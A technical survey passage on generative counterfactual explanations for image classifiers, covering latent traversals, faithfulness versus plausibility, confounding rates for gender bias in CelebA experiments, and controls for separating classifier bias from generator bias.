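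Rodríguez and colleagues also showed counterfactuals for many CelebA attributes to 20 people. The participants judged 41.9% of those from the spectral version to be non-trivial, compared with 38.4% of those from xGEM with DiVE's network design. The correlation between people's answers and the face network's was at most 0.37. The percentages aren't directly comparable with the table's because this test covered more attributes, but the much smaller gap between the methods suggests that the face network's answers exaggerate DiVE's advantage.

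DiVE's counterfactuals also varied less than its diversity loss might suggest. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports an average LPIPS distance between different counterfactuals of the same image of 0.044 for DiVE and 0.086 for its spectral version. The paper's diffusion method, which has no diversity loss, scored higher. LPIPS also increases when irrelevant details vary, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the counterfactuals show more of the attributes that change the prediction.

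### When attributes occur together

The methods define "separate" differently. DiVE's VAE treats attributes as separate if they vary independently in the training data, while DISSECT treats them as separate if a network can tell the edits apart. A user who wants to know which attribute changed the classifier's score needs a third kind of separation, in which one attribute changes while the others stay fixed.

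In the earlier lipstick example, half of the faces smile, and 70% of the smiling faces but only 30% of the others wear lipstick. If one number in the code recorded the smile exactly and another the lipstick, their total correlation would be 0.08. If the percentages were 99% and 1%, it would be 0.64. Because the β-TCVAE penalizes total correlation, it discourages the separation that the user wants, especially when the attributes often occur together. The VAE can lower the penalty by using one number for a smile with lipstick and another for departures from that pattern.

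Even independent attributes may not correspond to single numbers in the code. If the code follows a standard normal distribution, rotating it leaves the distribution unchanged, and a decoder that first reverses the rotation produces the same images. If the original code has separate numbers for smile and hair colour, the rotated code can have two numbers that each mix both attributes. We can't tell from the images alone which code is right, so the code a network learns depends on its design and training. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that such factors can't be identified in general.

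A user can check whether a latent coordinate changes only one attribute by applying the same change to many reconstructions and measuring the other attributes before and after. If a "smile" coordinate also makes lipstick more common, its effect on the classifier's score cannot be attributed to smiling alone.

### Naming attributes and missing ones

None of the methods names the attributes it finds. Lang and Mosseri leave the naming to the user, who might look at several edited cats and decide that a coordinate makes the pupils narrower. The name describes what the person noticed, but the classifier may respond to another part of the same change. For example, a coordinate called "glasses" may also darken the skin around the eyes. Naming attributes in retinal images takes medical knowledge. One of StylEx's coordinates matched hard exudates, a known sign of diabetic macular oedema that a layperson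 would see only as pale spots.

A feature that the generator cannot generate never appears in the ranking. When Lang and colleagues trained the retinal generator without the classifier, it produced only images that the classifier labelled healthy, and AttFind flipped none of the 1,000 predictions. That failure was obvious, but if the generator had omitted only one of several signs of disease, AttFind would have ranked the others with no indication that one was missing.

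A method can also miss attributes if the user requests too few. DISSECT with two traversals can't show three reasons separately, and DiVE's spectral version gives only one counterfactual per group unless the user asks for more. A high flip rate doesn't rule out missing attributes, because changing one attribute can be enough to flip a prediction even if the classifier would also respond to others.

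## What a traversal shows about the decision boundary

A traversal produces a row of images along one path through the generator's range, and the classifier scores each image. Suppose two neighbouring images score 0.46 and 0.55. The generator and the classifier are both continuous, so the score must pass through 0.5 as the latent code moves from the first image's code to the second's, which means the decision boundary crosses the path between these two images.

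The distance to a crossing is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, because another part of the boundary may be nearer. On the parabola used earlier, the limit was close. The search crossed at a distance of 0.99, and the nearest boundary point was 0.89 away. For photographs the limit is usually much looser. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that if adversarial images exist close to a photograph, the boundary must pass very close to it. A face may therefore need a much wider smile to cross the boundary when the search is limited to images the generator can produce, even though adding a faint pattern of pixels would also take it across.

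A crossing also tells us little about the boundary's shape. The slope of the score along the path is ∇f(x)·v, where v is the direction in which the image changes. This slope is one number, while the full gradient for a 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 components. Measuring the slope along all 512 dimensions of a latent code would still leave 48,640 dimensions of image space unmeasured. Even along the path, the score could cross the boundary and return between two images that receive the same prediction.

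Nor does a crossing identify the features behind the score when several of them change together.

### Two classifiers that no traversal can distinguish

The parabola shows that this last limit doesn't come from using too few images. The generator again turns a number z into the point (z, z²), so every generated point satisfies x₂ = x₁². Two classifiers have the logits

$$a_A(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 - 2, \qquad a_B(x) = x_1 + 2x_1^2 - 2$$

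and both convert the logit into a probability with the logistic function. Classifier A uses both coordinates, while classifier B ignores x₂. On the curve, x₁² equals x₂, so both logits are 2z² + z − 2 at every point. The table compares three generated points with two points that the generator cannot produce.

| Point (x₁, x₂) | On the curve? | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | 0.12 | 0.12 |
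| (0.781, 0.610) | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (1, 0) | No | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1.5) | No | 0.73 | 0.12 |

The gradients with respect to z also agree. At the crossing, the gradient in the plane is (1, 2) for A and (4.12, 0) for B, and the curve runs in the direction (1, 1.56). The dot product of each gradient with this direction is 4.12. A gradient search therefore takes the same steps with either classifier and returns the same counterfactual.

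Suppose x₁ measures how far the corners of a mouth rise, x₂ measures how far the cheeks rise, and the generator always raises the two together. The traversal then shows both changes. A user who concludes that the classifier responds to the cheeks would be right about classifier A but wrong about classifier B, and could not detect the mistake from the images.

The same argument applies to any generator. If f₁(g(z)) = f₂(g(z)) for every code z, the two classifiers have identical scores and latent gradients at every point a latent search can reach, so more restarts, smaller steps or a better distance measure cannot distinguish them. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove a related result for the data manifold. For any classifier, there is another that agrees with it everywhere on the manifold, but whose gradient in directions off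 the manifold can be chosen almost arbitrarily.

To tell A from B, a user needs evidence from outside the generator's range. In this example, one query at (1, 0) is enough. For faces, a user could edit a photograph so that the mouth changes but the cheeks don't, or collect photographs of posed smiles in which the cheeks stay low. A second generator, trained on more varied combinations of the two features, would also help. So would real photographs that the first generator reconstructs poorly, because they lie outside its range and two classifiers may score them differently. A user can also see that B ignores x₂ because x₂ doesn't appear in its formula, but it is rarely this easy to see that a deep network ignores a feature.

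If every image the classifier will ever receive lies on the curve, A and B always make the same decisions, and confusing them does no practical harm. The difference matters when the two features are no longer linked in images from a new camera, hospital or group of people.

### Credit for a feature the model does not use

Researchers have had much the same dispute about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. Calculating them requires some way to handle the features left out. An observational method fills them in with values that usually accompany the known features, while an interventional method varies each feature separately, regardless of how the features are related.

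Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared the interventional and observational methods on health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. The interventional method assigned body mass index no importance. The observational method assigned it some, because body mass index correlates with the features the model uses.

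Chen and colleagues argue that the right method depends on the question. A rejected loan applicant needs to know which features the bank's model uses. In their test on loan records, changing the features ranked highest by the interventional method reduced the predicted risk of default much more than changing those ranked highest by the observational method. A biologist may care more about the disease than about one model of it. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking recovered more of those genes than the interventional ranking did.

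A latent traversal resembles the observational method, because the generator changes features together as they occur in its training data. The cheeks in the example receive visible credit even with classifier B, just as body mass index did. This can be useful in cases such as redlining, an example from *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), where a lender's model can discriminate by using a proxy for a characteristic it never receives. Counting that characteristic as an influence helps expose the practice. But finding out which input the model uses requires an intervention.

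Interventions can produce impossible combinations of features, such as a very high body mass index with a very small waist, and the model's output for such a person may be meaningless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a compromise that breaks the links between features but only evaluates realistic combinations. For faces, this favours real photographs of posed smiles over images with pasted cheeks, if there are enough such photographs.

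### Confidence curves

Although a traversal cannot identify the features a classifier uses, it can measure how the classifier's confidence changes along a path. Joshi and colleagues did this in the xGEM paper with two networks trained to distinguish black from blond hair in CelebA. One was a ResNet, a standard deep network, and the other a small network with four layers. For each face, they plotted the confidence against the distance between the reconstruction and each image on the search path, then fitted a logistic curve:

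$$f(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(d - x_0)}}$$

Here d is the distance in the image and f(d) is the confidence in the target class. The midpoint x₀ is the distance at which the confidence passes one half, and k is the steepness. The log-odds of f(d) form the straight line k(d − x₀), so k is the change in log-odds per unit of distance. Confidence rises from 0.12 to 0.88 over a distance of 4/k. With x₀ = 2, this rise runs from d = 1.5 to d = 2.5 if k = 4, and from d = 0 to d = 4 if k = 1.

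Joshi and colleagues repeated the searches at several points during training. The curves generally became steeper as the networks learned to separate the two hair colours. When the two networks had similar accuracy, the small network's counterfactual was closer to the original image than the ResNet's. The small network at first mislabelled one blond face with high confidence, but later classified it correctly. For that face, x₀ fell in both networks during training, which suggests that the boundary moved closer to the face even as overall performance improved. These observations come from two example faces.

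Joshi and colleagues also fitted curves for about 4,000 faces and compared k and x₀ by hair colour and gender. The ResNet's curves varied less in steepness across faces at different distances from the boundary. In both networks, x₀ was small for blond men, which they interpret as lower confidence in those predictions. They present the curves as a complement to reliability diagrams, which compare a classifier's confidence with its accuracy but don't show how far an image has to change before its label switches.

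However, x₀ measures the distance to one crossing on one search path, so it can change with λ or the step size. The distance also depends on how much of the image has to change. Short hair covers fewer pixels than long hair, so recolouring it may require a smaller image distance even if the classifier is equally sensitive to hair colour in everyone. That alone could make x₀ smaller for men. Comparing blond men with short-haired blond women would test this explanation. Alternatively, the VAE may reconstruct blond men poorly because its training data contained few of them.

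### Comparing two classifiers through one generator

Comparing the ResNet with the small network is more reliable than interpreting either alone. To explain a single classifier, we have to assume that the generator changed only what mattered to the score. We don't need this assumption to compare two classifiers if both score exactly the same images, because any flaw in an image is present for both.

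Suppose one smile classifier switches to "smiling" at the fourth of ten faces and another at the seventh. They disagree about the fourth, fifth and sixth faces, even if the generator has also changed the lighting or added lipstick. The user can then examine these three faces, or show them to other people, to judge which classifier is right.

Joshi and colleagues used the same latent space for both networks but ran a separate search for each, so the networks scored different images. A stricter comparison would score the images from both searches with both networks. This would show whether the small network's closer crossing was also closer for the ResNet, or whether the two searches had gone in different directions.

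Disagreement proves that two classifiers differ, but they can also differ without disagreeing, as A and B show. A disagreement can also have an uninteresting cause. If one network is more sensitive to blur, the two may disagree on VAE images because of the blur rather than the hair. Blur would be the likely cause if one network's scores changed much more than the other's between photographs and their unedited reconstructions.

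### Plausible or faithful

The generator makes a counterfactual look realistic, so the image may reflect the generator more than the classifier. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) make this case in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, where three methods each alter a handwritten 9 so that a simple network with over 90% accuracy classifies it as a 7. Wachter's search in pixel space returns an image that looks almost identical to the original 9. A method that minimizes the network's uncertainty returns what looks like an adversarial image. REVISE, which searches a VAE's latent space, returns the most convincing 7.

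The network gives all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so the flip cannot show which image best represents what the network has learned. The VAE may have supplied the shape of the 7 in REVISE's image. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises the same concern about medical images, where it can be hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier's boundary, the generator's model of a normal image or an artifact of the search.

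Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from p(x|y′), the distribution of real images in the target class, and faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x|y′), the distribution the classifier has learned for that class.

An ordinary classifier doesn't produce images, so they derive this distribution from its logits. They treat the negative logit for the target class as an energy, which makes images with a high logit more probable. To draw samples, they start from random inputs and repeatedly move them toward lower energy while adding a little noise:

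$$x_{j+1} = x_j + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla_x a_{y'}(x_j) + \epsilon\, r_j$$

Here a_{y′} is the logit for the target class, ε sets the step size and r_j is random noise. The paper's formula leaves out the gradient sign, which the procedure needs. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the target class.

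Their own method, ECCCo, searches the input space directly. It adds two penalties to Wachter's objective, one for high energy and one for uncertainty about the class. They compared it with other methods on several datasets, including a table of California housing records. They used both ordinary networks and joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic data as well as classify it. Lower values are better.

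| Classifier | Search method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The REVISE results support the argument most clearly. REVISE's implausibility is almost the same for both kinds of classifier (0.58 and 0.59), although the joint energy models had learned much more realistic data. The realism therefore seems to come mainly from the VAE. ECCCo's implausibility fell from 1.94 for the other classifiers to 0.69 for the joint energy models, so its results show which kind of classifier had learned realistic examples. But REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo for the joint energy models, so a latent search can be faithful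 when the classifier and the generator have learned similar things.

The evidence for images is much weaker. On handwritten digits with a simple network, unfaithfulness was 0.243 for ECCCo, 0.247 for Wachter's search and 0.248 for REVISE. With a convolutional network, ECCCo and REVISE both scored 0.248. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the chosen distance and requires the classifier's gradients.

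A deeper problem is that a classifier's predictions don't determine its energy. With several classes, the probabilities come from the softmax function:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{a_y(x)}}{\sum_j e^{a_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{a_y(x) + c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{a_j(x) + c(x)}}$$

Adding the same function c(x) to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, because it cancels in the softmax. But it changes the energy, and therefore which images count as typical of the class. So two classifiers that make identical predictions for every image could receive different faithfulness scores. Training a joint energy model constrains c(x), while ordinary training mostly doesn't.

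### The case for realistic images

The main reply to Altmeyer and colleagues is that few users ask how a classifier treats unrealistic images. A doctor wants to know what kind of X-ray would receive a different diagnosis, and a search over pixels may find images that no scanner will produce. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue for staying on the data manifold because images there are more likely to arise from the process that produced the training data, and so show how the classifier behaves when nobody is trying to fool it.

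This reply works for a doctor who asks about ordinary X-rays, as long as the generator covers the X-rays the hospital receives. It doesn't help a security team, which has to expect deliberately altered images. It also doesn't help a developer who wants to know which features the network uses, because classifiers A and B agree on every realistic image in the example.

Some of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "faithful". *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* calls a counterfactual faithful only if it is realistic, realistic images near it receive the same class, and the change points almost straight across the boundary. A noisy image cannot meet this definition, but Altmeyer and colleagues would call it faithful if it matched what the classifier had learned.

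Whether a counterfactual meets the requirement about direction also depends on how the classifier behaves outside the generator's range. The step from (0, 0) to the crossing at (0.781, 0.610) is the same counterfactual for classifiers A and B, but it crosses A's boundary more directly. The cosine between the step and the direction straight across the boundary is 0.90 for A and 0.79 for B. The paper acknowledges that nobody can check the three conditions directly for high-dimensional images, and it uses substitute measures.

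### Mirror-CFE and the classifier's own features

*Looking in the mirror* (ICCV 2025) also addresses the concern about faithfulness raised by Altmeyer and colleagues. Its method, Mirror-CFE, uses the classifier as the encoder and makes the change in the classifier's last hidden layer. The boundary between two classes is flat in that layer, so a formula can give the nearest point on the boundary without a search.

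Let h be the image's hidden features, w the target class's weights minus the source class's, and b the same difference for the two constants. Mirror-CFE treats the boundary w·h + b = 0 as a mirror and moves the features straight toward it:

$$h_k = h - 2k\,\frac{w \cdot h + b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

The logit of the new features is (1 − 2k) times the original logit. If the original logit is −2, the target class starts with a probability of 0.12. At k = 0.5 the features lie on the boundary and the probability is 0.5. At k = 1 they are the mirror image of the original features and the probability is 0.88. The printed formula divides by the length of w once, which is correct only when that length is 1.

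This gives the nearest crossing in the hidden layer, which may not be the nearest in image space or correspond to any real image. To show the result as an image, Mirror-CFE still needs a decoder trained to turn hidden features into pictures. For larger images, the first decoder produced blurry or artificial results because the last layer had discarded fine detail. The researchers therefore added skip connections, which also pass features from earlier layers to the decoder. On CelebA-HQ, only 3% of images reached the target class when these earlier features were left unedited, probably because the decoder could copy the original face from them. Adding a module that edits these features raised the share to 94%.

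The learned decoder therefore still influences the picture, although in Mirror-CFE it is tied more closely to the classifier than an independently trained GAN would be. The researchers also compared the classifier's confidence in each picture with the intended confidence, and on digits, clothes and blood cells the average difference was between 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points. But training explicitly rewards this match, and a decoder could achieve it with changes that people can't see. The researchers report the measure only for their own method, so it doesn't show whether Mirror-CFE is more faithful than a latent search.

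### Adversarial endpoints as findings

The classifier assigns an adversarial endpoint to the target class, even though the image fails to show what that class looks like. Zaher and colleagues draw on Kieran Browne and Ben Swift's argument that an image counts as adversarial rather than explanatory when people cannot make sense of the change.

An endpoint that people cannot interpret can therefore still show something true about the classifier. The animal faces from REVISE, for example, flipped most predictions but on average stayed closer to other classes than to the target class. They are poor explanations of what makes an animal a dog, but they show that the classifier can label an image "dog" without the features people would expect. A method that keeps only realistic members of the target class would hide this weakness.

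Some of Mirror-CFE's images suggest a similar weakness. Mirror-CFE describes several of the first clothing and blood cell images past the boundary as adversarial. But after blurring to remove faint noise, about 99% of the first counterfactuals still reached the target class on both datasets. In at least some of these images, the classifier may be responding to a broad pattern that people don't associate with the class, which could also affect how it classifies ordinary photographs.

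If the endpoint is realistic, the classifier may have made an ordinary mistake. Stutz and colleagues consider adversarial images on the data manifold to be generalization errors, according to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. The pullover that lost its collar is one example. A distorted endpoint may only show how the classifier reacts to the generator's errors. Stutz and colleagues found that the quality of their generator limited the adversarial images they could make from CelebA faces.

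A user can keep these endpoints in a separate group instead of deleting them or counting them as successful explanations. The user can then look for the same change in real photographs, or make it with an ordinary image editor. If the classifier makes the same mistake on those images, the fault matters in use. A mistake that appears only in generated images is still a fact about the classifier, but it may matter only if someone deliberately submits such images. If a flip disappears when the developers retrain the classifier, it still applies to the version already in use.

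## Telling the classifier's bias from the generator's

Suppose a traversal is meant to add a smile to a man's face, but the final face looks like a woman's. The smile classifier may use gender, giving more feminine faces a higher score. Or the generator may have learned from its training photographs that women smile more often, and so changes both features together. The images can look identical in either case. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats a changed feature that doesn't cause the class as a possible sign that the classifier has learned a shortcut, but a generator can produce the same sign when the classifier has no such shortcut.

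White (2016) encountered the problem in *Sampling Generative Networks*, which did not try to explain a classifier. White computed a "smile vector" in a VAE's latent space by subtracting the average code of unsmiling CelebA faces from the average code of smiling ones. Subtracting this vector from a face's code removed the smile but also made the face more masculine.

The dataset explains why. Smiling men make up 17% of the photographs, unsmiling men 25%, smiling women 31% and unsmiling women 27%. About 40% of the men therefore smile, compared with 53% of the women. If each code is roughly the sum of a smile part, a gender part and unrelated features, the difference between the two averages is

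$$v = v_{smile} + \left(\frac{17}{48} - \frac{25}{52}\right) v_{male} \approx v_{smile} - 0.13\,v_{male}$$

Subtracting v removes the smile but also adds about an eighth of the difference between an average woman and an average man. White repeated some images until the four combinations of smile and gender were equally common, then recomputed v, and the gender change disappeared. The VAE could therefore represent smiles and gender separately, but the original v had mixed them.

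A latent direction can also mix attributes when it comes from a linear classifier trained on latent codes, as *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) points out. A gradient search doesn't use such a direction, but it has the same problem if one latent coordinate changes both the mouth and the jaw.

### The confounding rate

The confounding rate measures how often this happens. It is the share of counterfactuals in which an attribute that should stay fixed has changed, according to a separate classifier ĝ:

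$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{g}(x'_i) \neq a_i\big]$$

Here aᵢ is the original image's gender label, and the bracket counts as 1 when the counterfactual's predicted gender differs from it. If gender changes in 120 of 1,000 images, the rate is 0.12. The papers on xGEM and progressive exaggeration both print a formula that divides this average by the number of images again, which would give 0.00012, but the values in their tables are plain fractions of the images.

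"Gender" here means one of CelebA's two labels, which summarize features such as hair length, facial hair and makeup. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton and colleagues chose not to edit faces along this label, partly because the edit would only change a bundle of such features, and they recommend editing observable features instead. Editing observable features is also more useful, because a classifier that responds to beards needs a different correction from one that responds to makeup.

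### Hair colour and gender in xGEM

Joshi and colleagues trained two ResNets to distinguish black from blond hair in CelebA. They trained the first on all faces with either hair colour, and the second only on black-haired men and blond women. On the same validation images, the first was 99.3% accurate and the second 91.6%. The table gives the confounding rate for each network's counterfactuals.

| Original face | Network trained on all faces | Network trained on black-haired men and blond women |
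|---|---|---|
| All | 0.170 | 0.432 |
| Black-haired men | 0.455 | 0.772 |
| Black-haired women | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Blond men | 0.143 | 0.148 |
| Blond women | 0.048 | 0.502 |

One figure caption swaps the two networks, but the text and tables agree that the second is the biased one.

Both searches use the same latent space, so the generator's own link between hair colour and gender affects both columns. That link alone cannot explain why the rate for blond women rises from 0.048 to 0.502. If a classifier was trained on images in which only men had black hair, the search can raise its "black hair" score by making a blond woman look like a man. Black-haired women already have the gender that the biased classifier associates with blond hair, and their rate stays close to zero.

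The biased network may also need larger edits to flip its prediction, and the generator is more likely to change gender in a larger edit. Joshi and colleagues observed that the biased network's counterfactuals changed the background more than the hair. Comparing the two networks' images at equal distances from the reconstruction would show how much of the increase comes from larger edits.

The rate of 0.455 for black-haired men is harder to interpret, because nobody deliberately biased the first network. The overall rates imply that men make up about 52% of the black-haired faces but only 6% of the blond ones. A generator trained on such faces may add feminine features whenever it makes hair blond. The network was trained on the same kind of data, so it could also have learned to use gender as a clue to hair colour.

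The gender classifier is another possible source of error, since it may treat blond hair itself as a sign that a face is female. It originally mislabelled 1.8% of blond men as women, but only 0.2% of black-haired men. (The table doesn't name the positive class, but its accuracies fit only if that class is "male".) Joshi and colleagues recalibrated the classifier to make the error rates equal, which raised the rate for black-haired men to 1.8%. Errors this small can't explain a confounding rate of 0.455, but they were measured on real photographs, and the classifier may do much worse on blurred VAE images. The paper doesn't report the confounding rate on unedited reconstructions, which would show how often the VAE alone causes the classifier to label men's faces as female.

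### Smiles and gender in progressive exaggeration

Singla and colleagues ran a similar test with two smile classifiers, a biased one trained on data in which every smiling face belonged to a man and another trained on data with gender evenly distributed. They requested counterfactual images with scores above 0.9 for "smiling" and below 0.1 for "not smiling", then used a separate classifier to check the gender of the faces.

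| Classifier and requested expression | Confounding rate | Generated faces classified as women |
|---|---|---|
| Biased, smiling | 0.12 | 48% |
| Biased, not smiling | 0.35 | 82% |
| Unbiased, smiling | 0.07 | 52% |
| Unbiased, not smiling | 0.08 | 53% |

The last column helps show the direction of the changes. According to Singla and colleagues, the gender shares for the unbiased classifier match those of the validation set, so about 53% of the original faces belong to women. For women's share to reach 82% when 35% of the faces change gender, about 32% of the faces must change from male to female and 3% from female to male. We would expect mostly male-to-female changes from a classifier that learned to associate smiles with men. For the unbiased classifier, the changes in the two directions nearly cancel, as they would if most were random errors.

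The effect is much weaker when the edit adds a smile. By the same calculation, about 8% of the faces change from female to male and 4% from male to female. The paper's example images show faces that change gender as they gain a smile.

Each classifier has its own generator here, so the comparison is less controlled than the one in xGEM. The discriminator also rewards features that accompany the requested score, whether or not they affect it. If the biased classifier's generator was also trained on the biased photographs, all the smiling faces in its training data would have been men's, and it could change gender for that reason alone. Singla and colleagues note that a GAN trained on biased data will reflect the bias in its images. Scoring both generators' images with both classifiers would help separate the classifier's bias from the generator's.

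Singla and colleagues also tested whether people could notice the bias. Online workers saw rows of images and chose whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing. The test used 200 original faces for each classifier, and each row received eight votes.

The task was meant to show that the images help users notice bias, but workers chose "smile and gender" for the biased classifier in only 12.5% of cases. The paper counts "smile" as correct for both classifiers, which gives accuracies of 87.5% for the biased one and 100% for the unbiased one, or 93.75% overall. If "smile and gender" were the correct answer for the biased classifier, accuracy would be 12.5% for that classifier and 56.25% overall.

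Neither way of scoring is quite right, because gender did not change in every row. Singla and colleagues compare the 12.5% with the gender classifier's results and conclude that people detected the bias about as well as the classifier did. This conclusion fits the rate of 0.12 for added smiles but not the rate of 0.35 for removed ones. Similar rates also don't show that the workers and the classifier picked out the same faces. The workers' agreement on the biased rows was only slightly above chance (κ = 0.09). A better test would first identify the rows where gender changes, then count how many of those the workers recognize.

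The researchers say that the gender change was subtle but became much clearer beside the unbiased classifier's images. They add that a user would not normally have an unbiased classifier. A user with suitable data could train one as a control.

### Convincing changes made without a classifier

Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis (He and Gori, August 2026) swaps the features that distinguish two groups of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours. The edits don't use the classifier being explained, so they show how convincing a change can be when it comes only from the data.

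An encoder first turns each scan into a StyleGAN2 code w. A separating network then splits w into a common part c, which should describe features found in both groups, and a salient part s, which should describe what is specific to one group. Their sum has to reproduce w. To add a tumour to a healthy scan x, the method combines its common part with the salient part of a tumour scan y:

$$x' = g(c_x + s_y)$$

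Reconstruction losses alone do not produce a useful split between c and s. He and Gori therefore add a discriminator trained to identify the group from c, and networks trained to predict s from c. They train the separating network to make both tasks fail. With reconstruction losses alone, a separate classifier assigned only 53.5% of the edited scans to the intended group, compared with 93.9% after these additions.

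The final version also refines features inside the generator. Of its edits, 95.3% of those that added tumours and 91.4% of those that removed them flipped the evaluation classifier's prediction. For ACE, a counterfactual diffusion method guided by a classifier, the figures were 97.7% and 89.5%. When He and Gori changed the salient part gradually, the classifier's probability also changed smoothly. A user who saw a row of these images beside the classifier's scores could easily mistake it for a traversal guided by that classifier.

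These flips show that the classifier responds to something in the edit, but they don't show which part. If the tumour scans had come from a different scanner, the salient part could include that scanner's contrast as well as the tumour, and the classifier might respond to either. He and Gori acknowledge that, without strong assumptions, their method cannot identify the true underlying factors or discover causes.

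They present independence from the classifier as an advantage because the classifier's biases have less influence on the images, but this is a drawback for someone looking for those biases. The method can still provide a baseline. If smile edits made without a classifier change gender in 30% of faces and edits guided by the classifier do so in 32%, the data alone could account for most of the gender changes.

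### Controls for a suspected bias

The attribute classifier should be checked first, because the confounding rate depends on it. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, generally used human annotators rather than a classifier to label generated faces, because a classifier's own biases could enter the results. A cheaper compromise is to have people label a few hundred reconstructions and counterfactuals, and to compare their answers with the classifier's.

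If the classifier is wrong equally often in both directions, with an error rate e on generated images, an estimate of the true confounding rate is

$$C_{true} = \frac{C - e}{1 - 2e}$$

With a measured rate of 0.12 and an error rate of 0.05, the estimate is about 0.08. The formula does not work if the error depends on the edit. For example, a gender classifier that uses smiling as evidence that a face is a woman's may change its output when only the mouth has changed. Labelers should therefore see both smiling and unsmiling versions of the same faces.

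The next control uses the same generator and search with a second smile classifier, trained on balanced data. In White's figures, smiling men are the smallest of the four groups at 17%, so reducing every group to that size would keep 68% of the photographs. The original classifier can be retrained on an unbalanced sample of the same size to rule out the amount of data as the cause of any difference. If gender changes in 30% of the original classifier's counterfactuals and 10% of the balanced classifier's, the extra 20 percentage points probably come from what the original classifier learned. If both rates are 30%, the generator is a more likely cause. Balancing removes one reason to use gender but doesn't guarantee that the new classifier ignores it.

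A classifier trained on randomized labels provides another baseline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for maps that highlight important pixels, using a network trained to memorize shuffled labels. If an explanation is the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't depend on a real relationship between images and labels. The paper warns that someone judging by eye could mistake some of the random-label network's maps for legitimate explanations.

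For the smile example, the user shuffles the smile labels, trains a new classifier on them, and repeats the search with the same generator. Shuffling removes any general link between the labels and gender, so frequent gender changes would suggest that the generator is responsible. However, a network that has memorized random labels may change its prediction after a very small edit. The comparison should therefore use images that have moved equally far from their reconstructions, even if some must go past the classifier's decision boundary.

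*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports a related test with an untrained random network. The edits were small and the images stayed realistic, but almost 20% of them switched class. Since the network had learned nothing about the classes, a realistic change of class does not by itself show that an edit reflects what a classifier has learned.

The user should also repeat the original search with a second generator, trained on different or rebalanced data so that it doesn't learn the same link between smiling and gender. *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs* (2021) reports that a GAN reproduced the lower smiling rate among men in CelebA-HQ. The researchers swapped mouths between generated faces to make the rates more equal, then trained a second GAN on the new images. This reduced the imbalance, more for men than for women.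 They warn that a biased smile detector would pass its bias on to the rebalanced data.

If gender still changes with a balanced generator, the classifier is the more likely cause. If gender stops changing, the first generator probably contributed to the change, but the balanced generator may also be unable to make it. The user should therefore check that the balanced generator can produce smiling and unsmiling faces of both genders.

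### Undoing one attribute at a time

A more direct test undoes one change in the finished counterfactual and scores the image again. In a hypothetical example, a traversal adds a smile but also changes a man's face into a woman's, and the smile classifier's score rises from 0.10 to 0.90. Undoing only the gender change lowers the score to 0.89, while undoing only the change to the mouth lowers it to 0.12. In this image, the classifier responds almost entirely to the mouth, and the generator changed the gender along with the mouth.

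The same holds in log-odds, which rise by 4.39 over the whole traversal. Undoing the gender change lowers them by 0.11, and undoing the mouth change lowers them by 4.19. A log-odds shift of 0.11 would move even a score of 0.50 only to about 0.53, so the small effect of gender isn't just due to probabilities being compressed near 1.

The table gives this result with three other invented ones. In each case, the original score is 0.10 and the counterfactual's score is 0.90.

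| Score after undoing gender | Score after undoing the mouth | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.12 | The classifier responds to the mouth |
| 0.12 | 0.89 | The classifier responds to gender |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | The prediction flips only when both change |
| 0.89 | 0.88 | Either change alone is enough |

Undoing each change separately is therefore important, because a user who undid only gender and got 0.89 could not tell whether the result matched the first row or the last, where the classifier does use gender.

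One way to undo gender is to remove that part of the latent movement. If n is a direction of length 1 that predicts gender, z the original code and z′ the counterfactual's code, the new code is

$$z'' = z' - \big[n \cdot (z' - z)\big]\,n$$

A linear gender score then returns to its original value, though the image may still look different. The direction should come from data in which smiling is equally common for both genders, so that the correction doesn't remove part of the smile. Denton and colleagues balanced smiling when they computed directions for other attributes, but their makeup direction still sometimes changed beards or hair length.

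The user can restore the mouth by copying that region from the reconstruction and passing the combined image through an encoder and generator to blend the edges, much as in the mouth swaps described above. After either correction, people or a tested attribute classifier should confirm that the intended feature returned and the others stayed the same. Blending can also change the score, so the user should pass the unedited counterfactual through the same encoder and generator for comparison.

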